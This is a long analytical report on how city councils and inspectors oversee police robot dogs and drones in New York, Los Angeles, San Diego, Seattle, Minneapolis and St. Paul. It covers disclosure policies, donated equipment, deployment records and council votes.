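By the department's count, New York had used a Digidog five times. Police deployed one three times in 2021, and the police and fire departments each deployed one once in 2023. The robot was therefore a small part of policing in a city of more than eight million people. The low count also weakens the argument that separate disclosure would have been a burden, since police had far more time to write a policy than they spent using the robot.

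In December 2024 the inspector general published a separate audit of police drones, the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024). Police used drones much more heavily, reportedly flying more than 4,000 missions in the previous year. Their drone policy did not disclose that the aircraft could follow preset routes, fly fully autonomously, make two- and three-dimensional maps, carry two-way conversations or break windows. The policy also required one technical unit to operate and supervise every flight, but at least five other parts of the department had run their own drone programs without it. The inspector general could not assess whether police followed their own drone rules, because the department had supplied deployment records for only one bureau.

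### How rejected advice became law

The inspector general had first objected to the grouping of Digidog in a November 2022 report. Police rejected 14 of the report's 15 recommendations, including one to stop grouping similar technologies and write a policy for each. The inspector general still found that police had "largely complied" with the POST Act, but considered the law weak. In 2021, *Above the Law* had argued that the department disclosed far less than police in other cities with surveillance laws.

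The inspector general can't give orders, so it had few options after this refusal. It repeated the finding in 2024, with the purchase records as evidence. In 2022, it had also suggested that the council write the office's recommendations into law wherever the act was ambiguous. The council did much of this in May 2025, when it passed Local Law 56.

The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), an annual review published that April, describes the main changes to the act. Police must now publish a policy for each new and distinct surveillance technology. They must also address the unequal effects of the technology itself. The original act required them to address only the effects of the policy, which they could do by promising to be impartial. Police must now also record each time they share surveillance data with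 an outside agency, and audit their use of facial recognition. The amended act still gives the council no vote on whether police may have a technology.

On February 4, 2026, police issued new versions of their policies, including a separate one for Digidog and two other robots. The inspector general then revised the status of many earlier recommendations. The table shows the recommendations most relevant to robots.

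| Recommendation | Year made | Before February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a policy for each technology | 2022 | Rejected | Implemented |
| Disclose known safety hazards | 2022 | Rejected | Implemented |
| Name every outside agency that can receive data | 2022 | Rejected | Partially implemented |
| Track each transfer of data to an outside agency | 2022 | Rejected | Accepted in principle |
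| Set up a working group with council members and advocates | 2022 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Give the inspector general vendors' data policies | 2022 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Write a separate policy for Digidog | 2024 | Accepted in principle | Implemented |
| Address the unequal effects of the technology itself | 2024 | Rejected | Implemented |
| Add ways to check that use matches the policy | 2024 | Rejected | Rejected |

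By April 2026, police had fully implemented six of the 15 recommendations from 2022 and partly implemented three more. They had accepted two others in principle, were considering one and still rejected three.

Local Law 56 was probably the main reason police revised their policies. Police gave it as the reason, and the inspector general credited it too. But the department had already become more cooperative. It accepted all ten drone recommendations in March 2025, two months before the council passed the law, and at some point before 2026 it agreed in principle to write a policy for Digidog. A change of police commissioner in late 2024 may have contributed, or police may have expected the law. They still did not publish the Digidog policy until the law required it.

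Most of the recommendations that police still reject would let outsiders examine the department's arrangements or would test whether officers follow the published rules. Police are now more willing to describe their technology than to let others check those descriptions.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) covers what police call "tactical" robots: Digidog and two smaller machines on tracks, the PackBot 525 and the Avatar. It is a great improvement on the single sentence in a camera policy that came before it. It describes each robot's size and movement and discloses the arm, the thermal cameras and the gas detector. It also warns of falls, collisions, pinched fingers and battery fires.

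The policy bars police from using the robots for surveillance, crowd control, routine patrol or traffic enforcement, or to stop a vehicle or hold a suspect in place. Police also state that they do not use facial recognition or other biometric technology with the robots. The bans on surveillance and crowd control are significant because the 2021 camera policy contained neither.

The language on weapons is looser. In the section on restrictions, police write that the robots are "not designed for or equipped with any weaponry", which describes them but does not forbid arming them. The closest thing to a prohibition is in a later list of safety advice, where police write that the robots "should not" serve as a weapon or be used to cause harm intentionally, alongside warnings not to use them underwater or as a climbing aid. These passages can reasonably be read as ruling out armed robots, but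 San Francisco's ban is firmer. It uses the words "will not", and police there need the elected board's approval to change it. New York's police wrote their own rule and could announce a new use in an addendum.

In the same list, the police policy advises against using Spot in "routine home environments". The manufacturer's guide, as the inspector general quoted it in 2024, advised against using it "in home environments". Adding "routine" would allow police to use Spot during a standoff in an apartment. That exception is sensible, but the policy does not explain it.

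Approval to use Digidog has become easier to get. Under the December 2023 policy, only the Chief of Department could authorize it. Under the 2026 policy, a supervisor in the emergency services or technical assistance unit decides whether using it is appropriate. This may be more practical in an emergency, and it is closer to what the internal guide seems to have required all along. But the new approval rule is a weaker safeguard, even though the 2026 policy gives the public more information.

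### A robot that records nothing

In the new policy, police state several times that they do not "record, store, or retain" any video, sound or sensor data from the robots, although the robots may be able to record. In the older policy, they promised this only for video and sound, not for heat readings, gas measurements or three-dimensional scans.

Because the robot's camera keeps no footage, police can't build up an archive of the homes it enters or search the video later for evidence of an unrelated crime. This protects residents, but it also prevents anyone from reviewing what the robot did. If a resident complains that it knocked someone over or went into the wrong apartment, there will be no robot video to settle the question. Police acknowledge that they would have no footage to give a member of the public who requested it.

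The policy still calls for a written log of each deployment's date, time, place and purpose, along with the operator and the person who authorized it. It does not commit police to publishing the log, whereas California's AB 481 requires yearly public reports.

### Three robots in one policy

The inspector general counts the recommendation for an individual Digidog policy as implemented, although Digidog shares its policy with the PackBot and the Avatar. This is consistent with the test the office set in 2024, because the policy names all three robots and officers use them for similar purposes. This grouping makes much more sense than the old one. NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2026) now covers only pole cameras and handheld scopes.

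Some of the old problem remains, because the policy describes the three robots separately but then lists most of their capabilities together. It states that "the arm" can lift about 24 to 44 pounds, which appears to combine Digidog's limit with the PackBot's. It also lists thermal cameras and an arm as features of tactical robots in general, so a reader can't be sure whether the 25-pound Avatar has them.

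The new policy does not disclose that police bought a laser scanner or explain what it does, although it refers to "mission-specific sensor data" and warns people not to tamper with "laser components". In 2024, the inspector general had specifically criticized police for not disclosing that one Digidog could make three-dimensional models of its surroundings. Police may have stopped using the scanner. If they still have it, the policy omits a capability that the original POST Act already required them to describe.

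The section on unequal effects is also thin. Police write that they do "not believe" the technology affects any protected group unequally, and point to their safeguards. They give no figures on where they have sent the robots, although there have been so few deployments that a list would fit on one page. The 2021 protests were largely about that question. The inspector general still marked the recommendation as implemented, which suggests that the status shows whether police addressed a topic more than how well they addressed it.

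### What the policy leaves open about autonomy

Police state in the policy's one-sentence paragraph headed "Autonomous Operation" that trained personnel operate the robots manually, direct their movement and supervise every deployment. Elsewhere they add that operators stay at the scene and keep "continuous control".

The policy probably describes accurately how police use Digidog now, but it does not fully describe what Digidog can do. Boston Dynamics advertised the Enterprise model with unlimited Autowalk, which the policy does not mention. Police might have disabled the feature or never set it up.

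The policy's description of the arm is also doubtful. According to the policy, the operator directs "each movement" of the arm while watching live video. But Boston Dynamics sells the arm as semi-autonomous, and Spot can open a door without step-by-step steering. The description is accurate only if New York's officers steer every movement by hand and don't use that function, which is one of the arm's main selling points.

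Police could easily write a clear rule stating that Digidog has an autonomous walking feature, Autowalk, and that officers may not use it, or may use it only under certain conditions. Under the current policy, using Autowalk would contradict the department's description of its own practice but would not break an explicit ban. Police would have to publish an addendum describing the new use, with no comment period. The most important change they could make to the robot would therefore probably get less public review than the purchase of a new kind of camera.

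### Under a new mayor

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on January 1, 2026, five weeks before police issued the new policies. Since the council had passed Local Law 56 in May 2025, the policies are not evidence that the new administration changed direction. Mamdani has the same power over the robots that de Blasio used to end the lease and Adams used to bring them back, and the amended law does not limit that power.

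The Department of Investigation also had new leaders by April 2026, with acting officials serving as commissioner and inspector general. The POST Act calls for an audit every year, but the department published only three general reports on compliance between 2021 and the end of 2025. In the first, it gave up on checking whether police followed their policies because most were too vague to test. The robot policy is now specific enough for that kind of audit. The inspector general could ask for the deployment log, compare it with the list of banned uses, and find out whether anyone has switched on Autowalk.

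## Los Angeles, San Diego and Seattle: robots paid for by donors and grants

New York's police bought their two robot dogs in 2023 with asset forfeiture funds, according to Pusic and Garon. These funds come from cash and property that the authorities seize in connection with crimes, so the $750,000 purchase probably did not have to compete with schools or parks for money in the city budget. Police in other cities have received robots from private donors or bought them with federal grants. Pusic and Garon argue that cost alone is a strong reason for cities to limit robot dogs, but that argument is much weaker when someone else pays.

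California's AB 481 covers gifts and grants as well as purchases, but it has fewer requirements for gifts. A council must find that a robot is necessary even if a donor offers it, but it must find that the robot is reasonably cost-effective only if the department is buying it.

### The offer in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private group that raises money for the city's police department, offered the department a Spot robot worth $277,917. That is nearly four times the basic price Pusic and Garon give, presumably because of extras such as its arm. The Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, approved the robot on November 8, 2022. LAist reported that four of the five members of the city council's public safety committee recommended accepting it in January 2023.

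The full council was less sure, and on March 7 it postponed the vote after a long discussion (Hansen, 2023, *Los Angeles Postpones Approval of Dog-Like Robot for Police Use*). The delay was for 60 days, and some members worried that the robot would increase mistrust of the police (FOX LA, *LA City Council delays vote on LAPD robot dog*). On May 5 the council postponed the vote again (Audacy, *LA City Council to vote on LAPD 'robot dog' donation*). It accepted the gift 8–4 on May 23, after more than an hour of public comment against it (ABC7, 2023, *LAPD 'robot dog'*).

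Councilmember Traci Park said the robot would give officers "situational awareness technology in extremely high-risk situations". Deputy Chief David Kowalski told the council that Bay Area police agencies with robot dogs had praised them, LA Focus News reported. Councilmember Eunisses Hernandez objected to bringing "depersonalized, military-style technology" into city policing but was absent for the final vote, according to CBS News.

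Park and Hernandez were partly arguing about different things. Park was thinking of rare standoffs, where a robot with a camera is plainly useful, while Hernandez was worried about the kind of policing the robot might lead to. Their disagreement therefore depended on whether police would use the robot only in standoffs, which nobody could know in 2023.

### Conditions on the gift

The police wrote most of the conditions. Only the SWAT team, which handles the most dangerous incidents, may use the robot. LAPD's *"QUGV" Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle* (2023), a statement issued on the day of the vote, lists the permitted situations: active shooters, explosives, hostage-taking, natural disasters, hazardous materials, search and rescue, and barricaded suspects. The rules also ban weapons and facial recognition. For each deployment, the commander at the scene needs the agreement of the head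 of the counterterrorism bureau or a designee.

The council's main addition was an amendment by Councilmember Katy Yaroslavsky requiring the department to report every three months on where and why it had used the robot, how each deployment ended, and any problems. The council also reserved the power to change or suspend the robot's use.

AB 481 already required yearly reports and renewal votes, so these additions were smaller than they look. Yaroslavsky's amendment mostly made the reports more frequent, which, if someone read them, would have helped the council catch a problem early.

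### Seven known deployments

The public reports describe seven deployments. NBC Los Angeles' *LAPD reports 2 more uses of its robotic dog* covers the three from 2023, and LAPD's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) covers the four later ones.

| Date | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Standoff in Mid-City with a man who appeared to have a rifle | Dragged the rifle away with its arm |
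| October 17, 2023 | Standoff with an armed man who had fired into his neighbors' apartment | Sent video from the hallway |
| November 8, 2023 | Man with a gun on a bus in Hollywood | Formed a barrier between the man and the gun |
| September 2, 2024 | Search of a North Hollywood property after a police shooting | Opened a door and checked the yard and several rooms |
| December 21, 2024 | Search for a man wanted for an assault with a sword | Searched a neighbor's apartment |
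| February 11, 2025 | Armed man in a shed | Searched around the shed and kept the man in view until he fled |
| March 27, 2025 | Apartment building where a man with a rifle had barricaded himself | Checked the way in for officers after his arrest |

So far the record supports Park. SWAT officers used the robot only a few times a year, always in incidents involving a weapon or a police shooting, and the reports list no injuries caused by it. In several cases the department had a practical reason for choosing it. At the North Hollywood property, for example, thick vegetation and other obstacles would have made it hard to drive a tracked robot across the yard.

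The LAPD classed all four later incidents as involving barricaded suspects, but two deserved questions from the council. The North Hollywood property turned out to be empty, and on March 27 the suspect was already in custody when police sent in the robot. Both uses seem sensible, but they show how a permitted category can stretch to cover searching a building after the danger has mostly passed.

The December search raises the more serious issue of whether police were authorized to search a second home with the robot. Commanders had already approved the robot when police found evidence that the suspect might have climbed into the apartment next door. The robot searched that apartment and scanned a pile of belongings in the bedroom closet with its thermal camera. The suspect emerged during the search and officers arrested him. Police may well have had good legal grounds for entering, since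 the suspect was wanted for an armed attack. But the LAPD did not say what those grounds were, or whether commanders had approved the search of the neighboring apartment. It concluded that all four deployments had "adhered to all established protocols and procedures", and the police commission approved the report.

### What the council did with the reports

The council appears to have acted on the reporting only once, on September 10, 2024, when it replaced the quarterly reports with less frequent "bi-annual" ones. "Bi-annual" usually means twice a year but can mean every two years. The LAPD sent one report for the 12 months to June 2025, which is half the number required if the council meant twice a year.

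The report was also late. When the police commission forwarded it to the council on October 3, 2025, the first deployment it describes was 13 months old. By then the department was reporting about as often as AB 481 would have required without Yaroslavsky's amendment. No public report seems to cover the first half of 2024 or anything after June 2025, so there may have been more than seven deployments.

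There is a reasonable case for asking for fewer reports on a robot that police use four times a year, since the council has nothing to correct if nothing has gone wrong. But the missing half-year of reports is harder to excuse, because the council accepted the robot on the condition that it would receive them. There is no sign that anyone on the council asked for the missing reports.

The 2025 report also lists no costs. During the North Hollywood search, the camera in the robot's gripper developed a fault and the robot could not open a second door. The LAPD reports the fault but does not mention the repair or who paid for it.

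### Other gifts to the Los Angeles police

The robot was one of many gifts to the police, and the council has sometimes examined smaller ones more closely. In June 2024 the police wanted to accept two live service dogs worth $26,937. The Los Angeles City Council (2024) sent the donation back to committee and asked the police commission and the police foundation to report on how they vet donations. The donation returned to the council's agenda on September 10, the same day the council cut back the reports on the robot.

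A year later, the Los Angeles City Council (2025) adopted a committee report on license-plate cameras donated by the police foundation. In January 2026 it voted 9–3, with three members not voting, to accept three armored vehicles from the foundation, worth about $1.75 million. The public safety committee had waived its review, according to LA Council Watch's summary of the council's file, *LENCO Armored Specialty Vehicle / Metropolitan Division / Non-Monetary Donation* (2026). One vehicle has a rear compartment from which officers can deploy robots.

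LA Council Watch says the armored vehicles have no impact on the city's general fund, but also notes that a city department will maintain them. The gift may still save money for a while, because the vehicles it replaces dated from 2003 to 2008 and had become expensive to keep running. The robot dog, by contrast, replaced nothing, so any money the city spends on its repairs, batteries and training is a new expense.

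### San Diego's unanimous vote

In July 2026, San Diego's council approved the gift of a robotic tactical vehicle, the TAC-CAT, from the San Diego Special Weapons and Tactics Association, and no council member voted against it, according to Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026). Judging by its name, the association is close to the officers who will use the vehicle. Such a donor may know better than a council what a SWAT team needs, but it has no reason to weigh the vehicle against anything else the city could do.

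AB 481 gave San Diego's council the same power to refuse that Los Angeles had. The vote was unanimous, but members may still have examined the vehicle closely and liked it. The two cities may have differed partly because Spot was already notorious by 2023, after the protests in New York, while few people had heard of a TAC-CAT. If so, the amount of opposition depended more on a robot's reputation than on what it could do.

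### How Seattle reviewed its robot dog

Seattle is outside California, so AB 481 does not apply there, but the city's 2017 surveillance ordinance requires the council's approval before a city agency adopts new technology that can record its surroundings. In November 2026 the Seattle police announced that their bomb squad had a Spot robot. It cost just over $362,000, according to The Seattle Focal's *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026).

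The robot was part of a $1.2 million package that also included an $824,000 patrol boat and six communication devices. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid 75 percent through a port security grant, and Seattle paid about $304,000. If Seattle paid the same share of each item, it spent about $90,000 on the robot, more than the price of a basic Spot.

Seattle applied its surveillance ordinance without a separate vote on the robot. The Seattle Focal reported that the council unanimously authorized the grant on April 14, along with millions of dollars from other outside sources. Members did not discuss the robot or the city's share of the cost. Three days later, the city's information technology department finished its review. The department found that the robot could collect information that identifies people, but that a police policy the council had approved in 2023 already covered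 its surveillance capabilities.

The police describe a different order, saying the council approved the grant after a review of privacy and security concerns, KIRO 7 reported. The Seattle Focal is a little-known outlet, but it gives exact dates, while the police gave a one-sentence summary. The police may also have meant an earlier review, perhaps the one in 2023. If the Focal's dates are right, the council authorized the money before anyone finished checking whether the robot needed its own policy.

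The 2023 policy was probably the one on "remotely operated vehicles". The council reviewed the vehicles together with tools for extracting data from phones, software for mapping people's movements, and hidden cameras and GPS trackers. Critics complained at the time that the council had ignored recommendations from the city's surveillance advisory group, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023).

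Seattle's grouping resembles New York's grouping of Digidog with cameras, but it is easier to defend because Spot really is a remotely operated vehicle when the bomb squad uses it. But Seattle's police present Spot as a big improvement on their older robots, while the privacy review treated it as another robot of the same kind. The police advertise its ability to climb stairs and open doors, the same abilities that led New York's inspector general to call for a separate policy.

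The ordinance has had a much stronger effect on drones. A police spokesman said that because of the ordinance and its months-long approval process, the department had no plans to buy any, according to *Why police drones are flying in Seattle despite surveillance policy*, a Seattle Times article reprinted in The Daily Chronicle. Police drones still fly over the city, presumably operated by other agencies. Seattle's police could rely on a 2023 policy for the robot dog, but they had no approved policy that covered drones and would have to ask the council for one.

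### What Seattle's police have not explained

The Seattle police already plan to buy a second Spot. They have not explained why they need it, how they will pay for it, or how often they have used the first, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). The bomb squad has five other robots. The Seattle Focal found in dispatch data that reports of explosions and bomb threats fell from 73 in the first ten months of 2025 to 53 in the same period of 2026, and that neither of the two "critical" bomb threats in 2026 involved an explosive.

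A bomb squad buys equipment for the rare day when a device is real, and a robot that can climb stairs might save a technician's life, so those figures don't show that the robot was a waste. But they do make the second robot harder to justify without some record of what the first has done.

The department also said that Spot can't carry weapons, does not use AI to make independent decisions, and does not use facial recognition. The first claim is doubtful if it means that Spot is physically unable to carry weapons. Spot's arm can carry a suspected bomb to a container, so it could presumably also deliver an explosive, as the Dallas robot did. Boston Dynamics pledged in 2022 not to weaponize its general-purpose robots or help others do so, as Pusic and Garon note, but that pledge doesn't bind the police. A written ban that could be changed only with the council's approval would be more reliable.

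### Do gifts weaken oversight?

In these cities, how the council voted seems to have mattered more than who paid. Los Angeles considered the donated robot as a separate item, which gave opponents something to protest and led to two delays and a divided vote. Seattle spent its own money on part of its robot, but the council approved it without discussion as part of a large package. A police robot bought entirely with city money could go unnoticed just as easily if it were one line in a budget.

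Councils in all three cities nevertheless said yes. The closest any came to refusing was to delay. Los Angeles sent the two police dogs back to committee, and Seattle's council held up a federal security grant until the following year so that a committee could study the police department's spending plan. The council then approved $2.325 million for equipment that included "tactical robots", Capitol Hill Seattle reported. San Francisco's supervisors also accepted a gift of drones from their police foundation.

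This is only modest evidence that gifts weaken oversight. Police may drop some offers before they reach a council, and nobody knows whether these councils would have refused to buy the same equipment with city money. Councils can also turn down cheap or free equipment. In 2026, councils faced that choice in disputes over a drone grant in St. Paul and a free drone trial in Minneapolis.

The case against gifts is stronger on later costs. An earlier Seattle bomb robot cost roughly $350,000, paid for by a federal grant and a $70,000 match from private donors, according to the Seattle Police Foundation's *Arson Bomb Squad Robot*. Grants often require a local contribution, partly to give the city a reason to consider whether it wants the equipment. For this robot, donors seem to have paid that contribution instead of the city. When the bomb squad bought Spot, the city paid a quarter of the package,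 and it may have to pay for some or all of the second robot.

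## Minneapolis and St. Paul 2026: councils decline to expand police drones

In the summer of 2026, the Minneapolis and St. Paul city councils turned down police drone-as-first-responder programs that would have cost their cities little or nothing at first. Minneapolis rejected a free trial in July, and St. Paul's council withdrew a request for a federal grant in September. Neither decision took away drones that police already had.

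### From the 911 call to the live video

Minneapolis police have flown drones since 2022 and own 29 of them. Sahan Journal (2026) reported that officers carry them in the trunks of squad cars and launch them when someone already at the scene asks for one. A first-responder drone is instead kept in a dock, so nobody has to drive it to the scene.

| Step | What a person does | What the software does |
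|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | Takes the call and decides whether to send a drone | Shows the operator the call and its location |
| Launch | Gives the order | Opens the dock and takes off |
| Flight | Watches, and can take over | Flies to the address and keeps the drone steady |
| At the scene | Points and zooms the camera | Holds position and sends live video |
| Police response | Decides whether officers are needed | Passes the video to dispatchers and officers |
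| Return | Ends the mission | Flies back, lands and recharges |

People make the choices that matter most to residents, and many of their colleagues may be watching the same drone video. West Palm Beach Police Department's *Aerial Drone as First Responder (DFR)* describes a system in Florida that streams the video to the phones of responders, supervisors and command staff. Launching a drone takes very little human effort, and a city could probably automate the launch for some kinds of call without buying a new drone.

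St. Paul's drones can fly for 20 minutes and up to two miles from their docks, according to Combs (2026), in *Overview*, so the three docks don't cover the whole city. If a city leases a docked system with unlimited flights, the council can't count on the budget to keep the number of flights down, because police pay almost nothing extra to fly more often. The City of Berkeley, California, estimated that such a lease would cost $100,000 for the first year, plus $15,000 to install the dock.

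### The tie in Minneapolis

LaTrisha Vetaw, who represents part of north Minneapolis on the city council, asked for a drone plan in the spring. The resulting proposal was a free 75-day trial with Skydio, a California drone maker. Drones would have flown to 911 calls from two docks at a north Minneapolis fire station. Police would have deleted video within seven days unless it was evidence, and a public website would have listed each flight and the reason for it.

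About 40 people spoke against the trial at a committee hearing on July 8 and nobody spoke for it, according to Stern (2026), in *40 Speak Out, Zero in Favor*. The committee still voted unanimously to send it to the full council. Four members on the committee's May roster, listed in the City of Minneapolis' *Public Health, Safety & Equity Agenda* (2026), voted against the trial eight days after the hearing. They were apparently willing to let the whole council decide.

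Residents also sent in 165 pages of written comments, most of them against the drones. According to sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026), the minority who supported the drones complained about rising crime, illegal dumping and police who arrive too late to catch anyone. The comments show how strongly some people felt, but they are poor evidence of what the city as a whole thought. Council member Jamison Whiting heard from constituents on both sides.

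On July 16 the council split 6–6, and the contract failed. North News' *Controversial drone pilot program dies after deadlocked city council vote* lists the votes:

- **For:** Vetaw, Pearll Warren, Michael Rainville, Elizabeth Shaffer, Linea Palmisano and Whiting.
- **Against:** Aurin Chowdhury, Jason Chavez, Jamal Osman, Elliott Payne, Robin Wonsley and Soren Stevenson.
- **Absent:** Aisha Chughtai.

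Mayor Jacob Frey came to argue for the trial but had no vote. Osman had supported it until he learned who else used Skydio's drones. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council rejects police drone contract with controversial Skydio* (2026) reports that he told the council he was still open to drones from a company with "no contract with militaries that are killing other people". If he meant it, the same proposal with a different manufacturer might have passed 7–5.

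The council could stop the trial because its power over contracts covers even those that cost nothing. That power did not cover the drones police already had, and the council adopted no rule against first-responder drones. Police can still launch drones from a squad car under a state law that lists 11 situations in which they need no warrant. These include emergencies that risk death or injury, searches for missing people, and collecting information from a public area on reasonable suspicion of a crime. A month before the vote, Minneapolis officers had used a drone to find an armed man during an eight-hour standoff.

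Gupta (2026) reported in *Minneapolis City Council rejects Skydio drone contract, citing past ICE sales* that Skydio's drones would have replaced the department's current ones, which are made by DJI, a Chinese company that the federal government has banned from selling its products in the United States. As the old drones wear out, police will need another supplier, and the council will probably have to vote on that contract too.

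### The withdrawn grant in St. Paul

St. Paul's drone program was further along. Its police had used Skydio drones since 2023 and began flying them from docks on May 30, 2026. They then sought $200,000 from the U.S. Justice Department to expand the program through the end of 2028. News reports differ on whether the council was to approve an application for the grant or accept the money, but council members spoke of an application.

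The request reached the council at a bad time for the police, because on August 26 the council had unanimously called on the city and the county to end their contracts with Flock Safety, the license-plate camera company that Oakland also uses. The resolution did not bind the mayor, but she and the police chief announced the removal of the city's two cameras, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026).

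A week later, on September 2, the council voted unanimously to postpone the drone request. Power 104.7 FM's *St. Paul City Council hesitant over grant application for police* (2026) reported that Council President Rebecca Noecker asked who controlled the data, and Deputy Chief Kurt Hallstrom answered that the department keeps all of it and shares it with no other agency. Two members, Molly Coleman and HwaJeong Kim, said they would vote no. Opponents also complained that the item was on the consent agenda, the list of routine business that a council passes together with little public comment. In Seattle that April, a grant for a robot dog had gone through without any discussion of the robot.

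The day before the next meeting, police released a video of officers using a drone to help a child struggling in a pond. One opponent called it a "disgrace" for police to lobby this way. The rescue was still a real example of what the drones are for, and the council was entitled to hear about it. The council had said it would not support expansion until police dealt with members' concerns, and on September 9 it withdrew the request, according to MPR News' *St. Paul City Council pulls grant request for police drone expansion* (2026).

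Because nobody voted on the grant itself, there is no record of how many members opposed it, and police can ask again. The withdrawal also left the three docks in operation. Hallstrom had told the council that the department had no other money for expansion, so the decision probably kept the program from growing, at least for a while.

The council had a say only because the police wanted a grant. Minnesota's drone law limits how police use drones but, unlike California's AB 481, does not require an elected body to renew its approval every year. Coleman objected to deciding "this contract, that contract, this grant application, that grant application" one at a time, and wanted the council to settle its general approach first. A surveillance ordinance would be one way to do that. Whiting, who voted for the trial in Minneapolis, thought the city would need "a large overhaul" of its ordinances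 and oversight before it paid for a permanent program.

Neither council appears to have taken up first-responder drones again by early December 2026. In St. Paul, the dispute is now about the existing drone program. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder reported that residents rallied outside City Hall to demand that the city publish its contract with Skydio and then end it. The city has not published the contract, which makes it hard for residents to judge even the current program.

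### Four kinds of objection

Opponents feared that police would first use the drones to answer calls and later use them to watch neighborhoods. Vetaw replied that a drone would take off only after someone called. Skydio added that the camera would point at the horizon on the way to a call to avoid filming the homes below.

The leak of live drone video from San Francisco, which Wired reported that July, made these assurances harder to accept. In one recording, a drone answering a call about a prowler zoomed in on a young person wearing headphones on a roof and then flew away. The flight began with a call, as Vetaw promised, but it still filmed someone who had apparently done nothing wrong. Deleting video after seven days also would not stop a stranger from watching it live.

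St. Paul's written rules are also looser than they first appear. In *Public Safety Technology*, a page of questions and answers, the Saint Paul Police Department states that drones fly "only for calls for service", but it also gives "a large crowd event" as an example of how drones make people safer. Such a flight could be lawful, because Minnesota law allows drones over a public event when there is a heightened risk to the people there. But residents who worry about drones at protests have reason to ask whose call would be enough to send one.

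The U.S. Justice Department investigated the Minneapolis police after an officer murdered George Floyd, and in 2023 it found a pattern of bias and excessive force against Black and Native American residents. An organizer quoted in *Protesters condemn proposed Minneapolis drone contract over surveillance concerns* (Gupta, 2026) argued that a department with this record could not be trusted to run a drone program responsibly.

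Whiting drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He had worked for the city as a police reform attorney, and he wrote in *7.16.26 Scorecard* (Whiting, 2026) that experts kept telling him the surest way to prevent deaths was to have fewer tense encounters between police and residents. His example was an officer speeding to a report of gunfire when a drone could show that teenagers were setting off fireworks. The two sides disagree about whether police would use the video to avoid encounters or to find reasons for more of them. A trial might have given some idea, but only if someone had counted both the encounters avoided and the encounters added.

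Skydio, the drones' manufacturer, sent more than 100 short-range drones to the Israeli military after the attacks of October 7, 2023. It has also sold to U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), including a $25,000 drone that Forbes reported. Minneapolis had just been through Operation Metro Surge, a federal immigration operation in which two residents, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, died.

Some opponents thought it was wrong to do business with the company at all. Stevenson made a more practical argument, calling it "naive" to think ICE would not get data from Skydio. A city can try to address his concern with contract terms, encryption and audits, but privacy rules don't resolve the moral objection. Vetaw warned that the council could not consistently ban every company that works with a federal agency whose policies it opposes. That concern is fair, especially for equipment with few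 suppliers, but a council can refuse one contract without promising to refuse all similar ones.

Cost was the weakest argument against the Minneapolis trial, which was free. Whiting conceded that "there is no such thing as a free lunch" and that Skydio hoped to sell the city a paid program afterward, but the council would have had to approve that separately. Opponents also pointed out that the police department had gone $21 million over budget in 2025. In St. Paul, opponents there contrasted the drone grant with the mayor's plan to close a library. The city could not have spent a federal drone grant on a library, but it would have had to pay for any docks it wanted to keep after 2028. For comparison, the council in the neighboring suburb of Brooklyn Park unanimously approved a $4.6 million system with up to 12 drones, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Brooklyn Park Police Expands Drone Program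 with $4.6 Million*.

The choice of manufacturer seems to have decided the Minneapolis vote, since it changed Osman's mind. If so, the refusal is weaker evidence of whether the council would accept police drones than the headlines suggested. In St. Paul, Coleman's stated reasons were surveillance, privacy and civil rights, although many of the protesters came because of Israel.

### How much faster, and how many calls cleared

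Almost all the figures in the debate came from police departments or from Skydio. Police took an average of 7 minutes and 48 seconds to respond to calls in north Minneapolis. In its proposal, Skydio estimated that its drones could have reached 4,643 of the highest-priority calls there within two minutes, or about 17 percent of all calls in the area. The council's vote meant that nobody tested this estimate.

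St. Paul has flown its drones, and its police reported that the drones arrive within 90 seconds. A leaflet, Saint Paul Police Department's *Docked Drone Program* (2026), also claims that drones can arrive "4 to 7 minutes faster than officers". The leaflet appears to date from before the docks opened, and its claim looks like the difference between two travel times for a single two-mile trip, less than 3 minutes by drone and 7 to 10 minutes by car. It doesn't allow for patrol cars that are already close by.

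Minnetonka, a suburb of Minneapolis, has the most useful numbers. Its drones answered 413 calls in six months and arrived before patrol units 65.4 percent of the time, according to Skydio's *Minnetonka's Drone as First Responder program responds to 413 calls* (2026). Skydio makes drones, so it has an interest in favorable results, but the figure is believable partly because it means the drones did not arrive first in about a third of the calls.

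The evidence on calls cleared without an officer is thinner. Whiting cited St. Paul data showing that 11 percent of the calls its drones went to did not need an officer. Skydio reported that nearly one in five calls in Minnetonka ended without anyone "dispatching additional resources". That could include calls where an officer was already present, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither shows how often a drone operator wrongly decided that nothing was happening. If the operators' decisions were sound, though, not having to send officers to 11 percent of drone calls would help a short-staffed department.

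St. Paul police also counted arrests, and Combs reported 36 from 472 flights in the first 24 days and a total of 75 from 1,500 flights by early September. That is about eight arrests per 100 flights in the first 24 days and four per 100 afterward. Police may have begun with the most promising calls and then sent drones to more ordinary ones. If the lower rate persists, results from the first few weeks will overstate a program's performance, which is a problem for any 75-day trial.

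None of these figures shows whether drones reduced crime, injuries or the use of force. Todd Barnette, the Minneapolis community safety commissioner, complained that the city had lost a chance to collect its own evidence. That was a fair point, but the trial would have been much more informative with an outside evaluator and comparable calls that got no drone. In Berkeley, by contrast, the civilian Police Accountability Board asked a University of California law center for an independent review of a drone program, and the center presented its *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026) while the program was still a proposal.

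### Chula Vista's flight records and hidden video

Police in Chula Vista, a Californian city south of San Diego, began sending drones to emergency calls in October 2018, before any other American department. They publish the route and stated reason for their flights, so outsiders can check whether they keep to their ban on general patrol.

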